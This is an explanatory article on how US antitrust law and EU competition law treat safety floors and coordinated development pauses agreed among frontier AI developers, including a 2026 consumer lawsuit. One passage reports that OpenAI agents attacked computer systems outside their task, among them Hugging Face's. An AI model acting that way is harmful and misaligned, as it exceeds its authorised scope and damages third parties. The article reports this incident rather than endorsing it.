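# Antitrust law and safety agreements among AI developers

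## Safety floors and the law on agreements between rivals

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, limits the agreements that rival firms may make with each other. These are called *horizontal agreements*, and the familiar example is a cartel that fixes prices. The law also covers agreements that do not fix prices but restrict a product's quality, the research behind it or how quickly it reaches the market.

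That wider reach matters to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their leaders and employees want the companies to bind one another to a minimum of safety work or to a slower pace of development. Safety work here means testing systems for dangerous abilities, studying how to keep them under human control, and guarding them against misuse. It competes with work on making systems more capable, because both need the same researchers and the same *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips.

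A *safety floor* is an agreed minimum of safety effort, such as a share of research compute, that each participating developer must meet. A *coordinated pause* is an agreement among developers to stop or slow specified development for a time. Both are horizontal agreements (agreements between competitors) about research, so developers worry that antitrust law prevents them.

### Why a developer might want a floor

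Safety work slows development, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse how this affects competing firms. A careful developer pays for extra testing, gives up some lucrative products and sometimes delays a release. If the first firm to market wins the larger share of customers, data and talent, the careful firm may lose far more than it spent. If one developer cuts its safety budget to move faster, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs to avoid falling behind. The firms can all end up in roughly the order they started in, each with a riskier system than it wanted.

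Askell and colleagues describe the choice as a game between two firms. Each firm either cooperates, by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, or defects. Write *a* for what a firm gets if both cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if it alone defects and *d* if both defect. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other firm's cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

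Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + 1, so a firm does better by defecting however likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. Yet each firm gets 3 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. A penalty of 2 for defecting lowers its value to 3*p* − 1, which makes cooperating the better choice at every value of *p*. A promise alone would not change these payoffs, which is the economic reason for backing a safety floor with audits and penalties.

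The result depends on its assumptions. Askell and colleagues grant that being first may bring little advantage in AI, which would weaken the pressure to cut corners. They also grant that firms find it easier to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly than when they interact only once. Drug companies race too, but Askell and colleagues argue that they have not dragged down one another's safety standards because regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum for everyone. On that reasoning, a safety floor agreed among AI developers substitutes for one that the law has not supplied.

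In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed a coordinated slowdown that would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements come from interested parties, and neither estimates how much safety work competition has displaced. But they do show why a floor appeals to a developer that already wants to be careful: its rivals would bear the same burden.

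### From sharing information to pausing

Developers could agree on many things short of a safety floor. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms of collaboration, and the main ones can be ranked by how much freedom to decide for itself each firm gives up.

The mildest kind of agreement is to share threat information. Developers tell each other about security incidents, near misses and newly found ways around a model's safeguards, and each then decides for itself what to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced such an arrangement in March 2025, though its members have published few details of how it works.

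Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 with models that were already public. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. This is a guess, and ordinary commercial secrecy would also explain the choice. But testing an unreleased model shows a rival what is coming, so it raises a competition question that testing a public model mostly avoids.

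A common standard goes further, because firms accept the same tests or thresholds. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) called for an enforceable agreement on uniform safety standards, but said that safety collaboration should not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition. A standard for how to run a test can probably meet that condition. The next form, a minimum safety share, would find it much harder to meet, because each firm gives up some control over how it spends its research budget.

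The strongest form is the coordinated pause. In the version Felstead discusses, a developer whose model fails a safety threshold notifies its competitors, and all of them halt work on that type of model until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure. It is also the one a court could most easily read as a plain restriction of output.

Two recent proposals resemble a minimum safety share. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants developers to report regularly how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would then move compute away from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027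 would delay the start of runaway AI research by AI systems by about a year, though they say they are not very confident in any single detail of the plan. All three write for the AI Futures Project, a research group.

### A running example

How the law treats an agreement often depends on its details, so this section uses the following hypothetical agreement throughout.

> Five competing AI developers each commit at least 20% of their research compute to safety work. An outside auditor checks their records. A firm that falls short pays a penalty and loses access to a testing program that the five run together.

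An *enforceable floor* is a safety floor backed by audits and by a penalty or exclusion for firms that fall short. It does not cover prices, and on its face it does not require anyone to slow down.

A safety floor's effect on competition depends on where a firm finds the compute. Larsen and Dean give a sample disclosure in which a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research (the category that includes safety work) and 19% for serving customers. Even if all of the other research is safety work, safety gets only about 6% of research compute. The company could raise that share to 20% by moving roughly ten percentage points of its total compute out of capabilities research, which would cut that work by 15%. It could instead leave capabilities research alone and take twelve points from serving customers, or buy more chips and avoid cutting either.

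Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from customers leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capabilities research delays them. In the model's baseline, taking compute from customers, with the heaviest spending early, lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a less pessimistic starting assumption. These figures depend on the calibration and should not be read as forecasts. It is more certain that the same 20% floor can lead to slower research at one firm, worse or scarcer service at another, and only a larger bill for chips at a third. A plaintiff would have to say which of these harmed competition.

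### What the two laws forbid

In the United States, the central provision is *Section 1* of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any business contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement outright (the *per se rule*) and weigh the competitive harms and benefits of the rest (the *rule of reason*).

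Neither the wording of the rule nor its purpose limits it to prices. Buyers benefit from competition when products get cheaper, get better or arrive sooner. If a subscription costs the same next year but rivals have agreed to hold back improvements, the subscriber gets less for the money. Subscribers made this complaint when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

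The Supreme Court took the same broad view in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where it reasoned that competition improves the quality, service, safety and durability of what people buy, as well as its cost. US law therefore starts from the presumption that firms will compete on safety, so developers who agree on a safety floor are agreeing on something they are expected to compete over.

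The European counterpart is *Article 101* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements and looser coordination between firms that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. If an agreement is harmful enough by its nature, it is a *restriction by object* and the authorities need not prove its effects. The paragraph explicitly covers more than price, since its examples include agreements that limit or control production, technical development or investment. The third paragraph exempts agreements that meet four conditions: they must bring economic or technical benefits, give consumers a fair share of those benefits, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Article 101 applies even to a developer headquartered in California if the agreement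 restricts competition in Europe.

### Who can bring a case

Two federal agencies enforce antitrust law in the United States. The Justice Department can prosecute a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act as a crime or bring a civil suit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has only civil powers, under the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. The FTC says that relying on a separate statute makes little practical difference to what conduct it can challenge, because the Supreme Court has said that every violation of the Sherman Act also violates the FTC Act.

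State attorneys general can sue on behalf of injured consumers in their states. Most states also have antitrust laws closely modelled on the federal ones, according to FindLaw's *Antitrust Enforcement and The Consumer*. Private parties injured by a violation can also sue. In the European Union, the European Commission and the member states' competition authorities enforce Article 101, and injured parties can claim damages in national courts.

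| Enforcer | Most it can impose or recover |
|---|---|
| US Justice Department (criminal) | For a company, $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. For an individual, $1 million (subject to the same doubling rule) and 10 years in prison |
| FTC | An order to stop, with civil penalties for breaking the order |
| State attorneys general | Three times the loss to consumers in the state, under federal law |
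| Private plaintiffs | Three times the proven loss, plus costs and attorneys' fees, or a court order to stop |
| European Commission | 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year |
| EU national authorities | A national maximum, which EU law requires to be at least 10% of worldwide turnover |

Prison is the most alarming penalty but probably the least likely. The FTC says that criminal prosecutions typically concern intentional and clear violations, such as price fixing and bid rigging. State attorneys general have historically not pursued criminal cartel cases, according to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. A safety floor that its members announce publicly and let an auditor inspect bears little resemblance to a secret cartel.

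Civil claims are the more realistic threat, mainly because of *treble damages*, the three-times rule in the table. Suppose subscribers proved that the running example had cost them $200 million. The award would be $600 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the five developers, because US law makes each defendant liable for the full amount. Private plaintiffs also need no official's permission to sue, so the risk would remain even if the Justice Department approved of the floor and took no action against the developers. European courts award compensation for the actual loss, without tripling it. The larger financial risk in Europe is fines, which the Commission can set as high as €4 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion.

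### The argument that the law stands in the way

Antitrust law first appeared in this literature in 2019, when Askell and colleagues recommended that developers pool resources on shared research problems, provided that they did so in a way that helped competition and complied with antitrust law. They said little more about it. A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) discussed the subject in a short appendix to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Their report was about how developers could prove their safety claims to each other and to outsiders, and some of its methods needed rivals to cooperate. They warned that US courts had consistently rejected safety as a defence of anticompetitive conduct, and they counted slower progress among the harms that cooperation can do. But they also wrote that many collaborations help consumers, and that developers should avoid letting the goal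 of trust become cover for those that do not.

Later writers put more weight on companies' fear of antitrust law than on what the law prohibits. Felstead allows that most safety collaborations might survive a challenge, but argues that the uncertainty is enough to deter a cautious company. The Supreme Court had warned in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) that the threat of criminal punishment could lead businesses to avoid useful conduct close to the legal border. Brookings relied on that passage in 2024 to urge the government to clear safety collaboration in advance.

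Drawn together and applied to safety floors, the argument has five premises:

1. **Agreement.** A safety floor is an agreement between competitors, as opposed to a set of decisions that each firm takes alone. The running example plainly is one. Public statements followed by similar conduct are a harder case.
2. **Restraint.** The floor restricts competition in research, quality or output in a way that Section 1 or Article 101 condemns unless something excuses it.
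3. **No justification.** The added safety does not excuse the restriction.
4. **No exemption.** No *exemption*, meaning a rule of law that takes specified conduct outside antitrust liability, covers the floor.
5. **Deterrence.** The resulting legal risk keeps developers from making floors that they would otherwise make. This is a claim about how companies behave, so it could be true of a floor that a court would have upheld, and false of an unlawful one that no developer wanted in the first place.

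## When public statements and parallel restraint count as an agreement

Section 1 allows a developer to slow down on its own, so a plaintiff who cannot prove an agreement with a rival loses, no matter how much competition has suffered. An agreement is hardest to prove when nobody signs anything, as when one firm announces a policy, its rivals praise or copy it, and development slows.

### Matching a rival without agreeing

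A developer that delays a model because its own tests alarmed it has made an independent choice. If its rivals notice the delay, conclude that they can now take longer too without falling behind, and do so, this is *conscious parallelism*, in which rivals knowingly match each other without agreeing to. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the Supreme Court described how a few large firms can keep prices high by recognising that they all gain from it, and called the process "not in itself unlawful". Buyers may end up no better off than under a cartel. The usual reason for tolerating the practice is that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore what its competitors are visibly doing.

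In *Brooke Group*, a case about cheap cigarettes, the Court doubted that the tobacco companies could have kept prices in step without talking, partly because they sold so many types of product and had so many ways to discount them. AI developers would find it even harder to match each other's restraint without talking, because outsiders can read a competitor's price list but cannot see how much compute its researchers used last month. If several developers slowed down for a long time, and had not all been reacting to the same accident or chip shortage, a court might well suspect that they had talked.

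### How courts infer an agreement

Companies can form an agreement under Section 1 without signing anything or meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. It asked them to stop supplying their better films to cinemas that charged less than 25 cents or showed double features. The distributors largely complied. The government had no direct proof that they had discussed the plan among themselves, but the Supreme Court held that it did not need any. Each distributor knew that the plan called for joint action and that the others had received the same proposal, and each took part. Each would also have risked losing business by imposing the terms alone.

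Later decisions made such inferences harder to draw. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to sell at a loss and drive them out of the market. The Court said that plaintiffs relying on ambiguous evidence must offer something that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the defendants acted independently. It added that plaintiffs need stronger evidence if the alleged plan makes no economic sense. The stronger-evidence rule would help AI developers very little, because a shared slowdown makes obvious economic sense when each firm saves money on research without falling behind the others.

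*Matsushita* governs a case after the parties have exchanged evidence. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) set the test a complaint must meet to reach that stage. Subscribers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories, relying mainly on the fact that the companies had stayed out. The Court required facts that make an agreement plausible, and held that parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy were not enough. The subscribers also quoted one company's chief executive, who had told a newspaper that competing in a neighbour's territory might make quick money but "doesn't make it right". The Court read the remark alongside his other published comments, which called that business unsustainable, and saw an ordinary commercial reason for staying out.

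Lawyers use the term *plus factors* for the additional facts that distinguish an agreement from mere parallel conduct. Courts have no fixed list, but they commonly look for conduct that would hurt a firm if it acted alone, a shared motive to conspire, private contacts between the firms, and an abrupt change of course by all of them at about the same time. Developers who campaign for safety floors supply some of this evidence themselves when they argue that slowing down alone would hurt any company. If several of them then slow down together, a plaintiff can cite that argument as evidence that they agreed to do so.

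The factors are weaker evidence of an agreement than they may look. A firm that slows because it expects its rivals to slow too is not acting against its own interest, and conscious parallelism can produce the same behaviour without an agreement. In the *Musical Instruments* litigation (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states affirmed the dismissal of a claim that guitar makers had agreed on minimum advertised prices. The makers had adopted similar policies over several years and had attended the same trade association meetings. The court found that each maker had its own reason to adopt the policy, because a very large retailer was pressing all of them to do so, and that attending the meetings did not suggest a conspiracy.

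Executives' public remarks can still count against them. In October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told investors that his airline had prepared a fee for the first checked bag but did not want to charge it while Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, did not. Delta announced its own fee within two weeks, and AirTran followed a week later. A federal court let passengers proceed with their conspiracy claim in 2010 but granted the airlines summary judgment in 2017, after the passengers had seen the companies' internal documents. A claim based on suggestive public remarks may therefore survive *Twombly* and still fail under *Matsushita* if the private record points to independent decisions.

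### Invitations to collude

If one firm proposes an unlawful agreement and its rival ignores the proposal, Section 1 does not apply, because the firms have not agreed to anything. The FTC uses the FTC Act instead, on the theory that inviting a competitor to collude is itself an unfair method of competition. It reasons that the invitation has no legitimate business purpose and may succeed without leaving further evidence.

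The FTC applied the theory to a public statement in its 2006 case against Valassis, one of only two American publishers of the coupon booklets that come with Sunday newspapers. On a call with investors, the chief executive described in detail how Valassis would raise prices and leave its rival's customers alone, and said it would return to the price war if the rival did not respond in kind. The FTC concluded that he was addressing the rival, and that investors did not need that much detail. Valassis settled, as companies have generally done in these cases, so courts have had little chance to test the theory. Private plaintiffs cannot bring a federal claim under the theory, because only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act.

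### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 is broader than Section 1 because it covers *concerted practices* as well as agreements. In the *Dyestuffs* case (1972), the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination, short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. A firm may still adapt intelligently to what its competitors do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that removes the uncertainty about what each will do next.

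In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors could amount to a concerted practice. Representatives of five Dutch mobile operators had met once in 2001 and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The court also confirmed a presumption that firms which take part in such a discussion and stay in the market use what they learned. The firms have to prove that they did not, whereas an American plaintiff would have to show that the discussion produced a common commitment.

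European law is less severe about announcements. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that producers had not broken the law merely by announcing their prices to customers every quarter, and that parallel prices prove coordination only when nothing else plausibly explains them. The European Commission has been more suspicious. In its 2011 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, it accepted that a genuinely public announcement by one firm is generally lawful, but warned that a series of announcements in which competitors respond to each other could be a way to reach a common understanding. The Commission replaced those guidelines in 2023 but kept this concern.

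### Four ways to slow down

The simplest case is a unilateral commitment. A developer announces that it will let outside evaluators into its offices, or that it will not train a certain kind of model this year, regardless of what its rivals do. Neither Section 1 nor Article 101 applies to this, even if the developer says it hopes others will follow. The only risk is in Europe, where an unusually detailed account of future plans could become the first part of a concerted practice if competitors respond to it.

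A promise to pause if rivals verifiably do the same is much more delicate. In the two-firm game described earlier, a firm got its highest payoff, 4, by carrying on while its rival paused. If one firm credibly promises to do whatever its rival does, the rival can no longer get 4. It gets 3 if it pauses and 1 if it carries on, so it pauses. The promise therefore has much of the effect of a coordinated pause without any exchange of commitments, which appeals to people worried about AI but would concern an antitrust lawyer.

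Until a rival responds, the promise creates no liability under Section 1, though the FTC could compare it with the Valassis call. If a rival pauses and proves it in the way the first developer asked, *Interstate Circuit* becomes a close precedent, because the rival has knowingly joined a plan that needed joint action. The rival could argue that it had its own reasons for pausing, but a firm that pauses only for its own reasons has little need to prove the pause to a competitor. The verification that makes the promise useful would therefore also help prove an agreement. A developer could lower the risk by addressing its commitment to a government and by tying its pause to a danger found in testing, without referring to what competitors do.

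Whether a public endorsement of a rival's proposal counts as an agreement depends on what the executives say. "The danger is real and the industry should slow down" is an opinion about policy, while "We will stop training larger models in January if you will" is close to an acceptance. Most real statements fall between the two, and a court would consider them alongside what the firms did next.

Private talks on the details carry the most risk, although talking alone is not an offence in the United States. Engineers from rival companies can discuss how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge without limiting what anyone builds. If they also discuss release dates or how much compute each firm will devote to capabilities research, an American plaintiff gains evidence of private contact, which most parallel-conduct cases lack, and a European authority may need little evidence beyond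 the meeting.

### September 2026

The events behind the first lawsuit on the subject included something close to each of the four. On the morning of Saturday, September 12, Amodei published his essay. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI systems were increasingly speeding up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that companies had done so, not halting training or technical progress.

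Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give independent evaluators ongoing access, similar to that of its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, regardless of what other developers did. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support. Huamani quotes his request that the government mediate the discussions "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations.

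The replies came within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Early in the afternoon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman went further than the other two. He called the commitment to independent evaluators a great idea and added "we will do the same", in the post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026).

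Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of consistent safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters that the company had been engaging with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not think the three needed a waiver. He compared their cooperation to that of airlines on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

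The legal question depends heavily on what those conversations covered. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that people familiar with the conversations described at least some of them as talks about creating an industry standards body. Such a body could publish voluntary testing methods, or it could limit how fast its members develop new models.

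### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693). The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies violated Section 1 through a horizontal agreement to slow improvements to their competing products. They seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

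The plaintiffs object that four competitors chose a slower pace together, at subscribers' expense. According to Huamani, they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Whether such an agreement would be unlawful per se is a separate question from whether it exists.

To show that an agreement exists, the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public material. Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes in the complaint. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer, the replies as acceptance and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They also cite the July statement in which employees of the leading developers described the pressure not to slow down alone.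 *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT, adds that the plaintiffs allege a working group of competitors dating from July. If they can support that allegation with names and dates, it may matter more than all the posts of September 12.

The comparison with *Interstate Circuit* is serious. Amodei proposed a plan that depended on joint action, everyone could see whom he was addressing, and the leaders of three competitors endorsed it the same day. The plaintiffs can also point to private contacts, which OpenAI's policy chief confirmed, and to a shared motive, since Amodei's plan was meant to preserve each company's commercial advantage. This is considerably more evidence than the subscribers had in *Twombly*.

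It is hard to say what the four companies agreed to do. The film distributors received precise terms and put them into effect, but nobody on September 12 named a limit, a date or a type of model. Berkowitz remarked the next day that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Musk endorsed a diagnosis, and Hassabis said explicitly that the details remained open. The only concrete promise anyone matched was Altman's on evaluators. Letting evaluators in does not slow a company down, although Amodei called it the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Evaluators could help the companies police a slowdown agreement if one existed, but that does not prove that one exists.

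The plaintiffs stress Amodei's request for a waiver, which they say shows that the companies knew they were coordinating. They say Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. The request could as easily support the defence. Asking for permission to hold certain conversations is some evidence that Amodei had not yet held them, and he presented coordination on pace as a later step that needed the government's help. Altman's remark is less helpful to OpenAI, but he was referring to starting work on public confidence in safety, which need not involve any limit on development.

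The timing also has an innocent explanation. All four companies faced the same public alarm about AI escaping human control, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Under that pressure, executives could have endorsed the same policy on the same day without promising each other anything. This defence is strongest for SpaceXAI, since Lehane mentioned only Anthropic and Google as OpenAI's partners in the talks. The case against the other three has a reasonable chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, because it rests on private contacts as well as parallel statements. Proving an agreement on pace would probably require internal messages or meeting notes that describe one.

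Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Courts have long treated the binding rules of an association of competitors as an agreement among its members. If the body adopted a minimum safety standard that its members had to meet, nobody would need plus factors to find an agreement, and the remaining question would be whether the standard restrained competition.

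### Have subscribers lost anything?

An agreement can violate Section 1 before anyone carries it out. A private plaintiff who wants damages must also prove a loss to "business or property", which is the weakest part of the case in *Buist*. The plaintiffs allege an adequate kind of harm and buy directly from the defendants, but they sued less than a week after the alleged agreement was formed, which left little time for it to delay any product.

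To calculate a loss, plaintiffs would have to show how quickly the products would have improved without the agreement. If the agreement delayed an improvement by three months, and subscribers would have paid another $2 a month for it, each subscriber would have lost $6. Ten million subscribers would have lost $60 million, which treble damages would raise to $180 million. Small individual losses can therefore support a very large claim. Once a plaintiff has proved that the violation caused some loss, courts allow some estimation of the amount.

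Proving that the agreement caused any loss is harder. Amodei himself expected progress to seem fast even after a slowdown, so subscribers may have to argue that they should have received more improvements even though they saw frequent ones. They would also have to separate delays caused by the agreement from delays each company would have chosen anyway, for example after a failed safety test or an accident with its own agents. A slowdown in research inside the companies might also take many months to affect what subscribers can use, and it might affect Claude and Grok very differently, which would make it harder to treat all the subscribers as one class.

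The request for an injunction avoids much of this, because a plaintiff can obtain one by showing a threatened loss. The threat must still come from an actual or likely violation, and a judge would have to tell the companies what to stop doing. An order against agreeing on release dates or on cuts to research compute would be clear enough, but an order against "slowing down" would be too unclear, since each company remains free to do that alone.

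## How US courts classify an agreement to limit development

A plaintiff who proves an agreement must also show that it restrains competition unreasonably. The court's classification of the agreement determines how hard that is. For example, it would determine whether five developers with a 20% safety floor could argue about markets, prices and the pace of research, or would lose before they could raise those arguments.

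### Three levels of scrutiny

A plaintiff can win most quickly under the per se rule, which applies to a short list of agreements between competitors, chiefly those that fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. Once the plaintiff proves that the agreement exists and belongs on the list, the court does not ask how it affected the market or why the firms made it. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court described such agreements as "plainly anticompetitive" and so often lacking "any redeeming virtue" that courts can presume them illegal. But it refused to apply the rule to the composers in that case, who had jointly sold a single licence to all their songs at one price, because broadcasters could not practically have bought the songs one by one.

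Most other agreements get the full rule of reason. The Supreme Court set out the modern steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), a case about contracts that stopped shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition. Higher prices, lower output or worse quality would be direct evidence. The plaintiff can also show that the firms have *market power*, meaning that they can raise prices or worsen their terms without losing too much business, and add some evidence that the agreement harms competition.
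2. The firms then show that the agreement also has a benefit for competition.
3. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefit.

American Express won at the first step. The plaintiffs had proved that shops paid higher fees, but not that the card market as a whole, which included cardholders, had become less competitive.

In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the plaintiffs succeeded at all three steps of the rule of reason. The NCAA, which governs American college sport, limited the education-related benefits that colleges could offer athletes, and it did not dispute its power over the market for their labour. It defended the limits by arguing that fans value amateur sport. The trial judge found that looser limits would preserve that appeal equally well, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed, but it warned judges not to strike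 down an agreement merely because they can imagine a slightly less restrictive one. The Court also cited a count of 897 rule-of-reason cases since 1977, which found that the plaintiff had failed to prove a substantial harm to competition in 809 of them. That count includes agreements between suppliers and dealers, which courts treat more leniently than agreements between rivals, so it probably overstates the chances that an agreement among five competing AI developers would survive.

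Courts use a shorter analysis, called the *quick look*, when someone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that an arrangement would hurt customers (*California Dental Association v. FTC*, 1999). The plaintiff can then skip the detailed market analysis, and the firms must justify the arrangement. The Supreme Court rejected a quick look in that case because a dental association's limits on advertising might have prevented misleading claims.

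In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed to withhold X-rays that insurers wanted for checking claims. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule but condemned the agreement without an elaborate study of the industry. This case should worry AI developers more than most price-fixing decisions, because the dentists had agreed only to withhold something their customers wanted.

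### Naked and ancillary limits

A limit on competition is *naked* if the firms do nothing together except limit competition. An *ancillary restraint* is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint activity, and a court judges the restraint and the activity together, normally under the rule of reason.

*Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985) is a simple example. Two retailers, one selling appliances and the other building materials, built a store together in Illinois, and each promised not to sell the other's goods there. Without the joint store, those promises would have looked like an unlawful division of the market. The federal appeals court in Chicago applied the rule of reason, because neither retailer would have joined the project if the other could have used the store to take its customers.

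The five developers in the running example also run a joint testing program. Rules that keep test results away from product teams or require each member to contribute compute would be ancillary to that program. The 20% floor is harder to defend as ancillary, because the developers could run the tests without controlling how each member divides the rest of its research budget.

The argument is stronger if the developers also share the safety research that the floor requires them to fund. Suppose a study costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of the five. No developer would pay for it alone, although it is worth $20 million to them together. If each must contribute $2 million, the study goes ahead and each gains a net $2 million. The floor would then keep members from free riding on one another's research, which is a standard reason for treating a restraint as ancillary. That reason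 does not apply if each firm keeps its research to itself.

### The macaroni recipe

The closest appellate decision on an agreement to fix the share of an input concerns macaroni manufacturers. The best macaroni contains only durum, a wheat that costs more than bread wheat. In August 1961, as drought shrank the harvest, members of the National Macaroni Manufacturers Association resolved that millers should offer and manufacturers should use a blend of half durum and half other wheat. The association's active members were 84 of the country's 125 significant manufacturers and accounted for 70% of sales. Most manufacturers followed the resolution, though it set no penalty for those who did not.

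In *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1965), the appeals court in Chicago upheld the FTC's finding of per se unlawful price fixing. The manufacturers had agreed to use less durum wheat, not to set the price of macaroni. Because they bought most of what the mills produced, their agreement held down the price of durum. Domestic use fell by about 9 million bushels in a year, to 14 million, while exporters bought 16 million and another 5 million went unused. There was also strong evidence of purpose, since a milling executive had warned the August meeting that continuing with pure durum could lead to "astronomical prices".

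The macaroni makers lost because of their recipe's effect on the price of wheat. A safety floor also fixes the proportions in which rivals combine their inputs, and its members might dominate their market as thoroughly as the macaroni makers did, but a 20% floor does not reduce the developers' demand for chips and could well increase it. The Seventh Circuit also noted that the FTC had not condemned every effort to standardise products or cope with a shortage.

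The case would be a more serious threat to developers who agreed to limit the total compute they buy. Such an agreement would reduce demand from some of the largest buyers of chips. If internal messages showed that the developers welcomed the prospect of cheaper chips, a court could treat the limit as price fixing, whatever they had said about safety.

### The carmakers and smog

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Time's report on the complaint, *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, described a "blow-by" device that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost buyers $5 to $10. All cars had the device starting with the 1963 models, but the Justice Department alleged that the companies could have installed it a year earlier and had agreed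 to wait. The companies denied any wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government wanted.

That joint work was based on a 1955 agreement to share patents and technical data. As a federal judge described it in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the agreement also barred each company from releasing information about a pollution device, or announcing that it would use one, unless the others agreed. A carmaker with a cleaner engine therefore needed its rivals' permission to use it to win customers or to show regulators what the rest of the industry could do.

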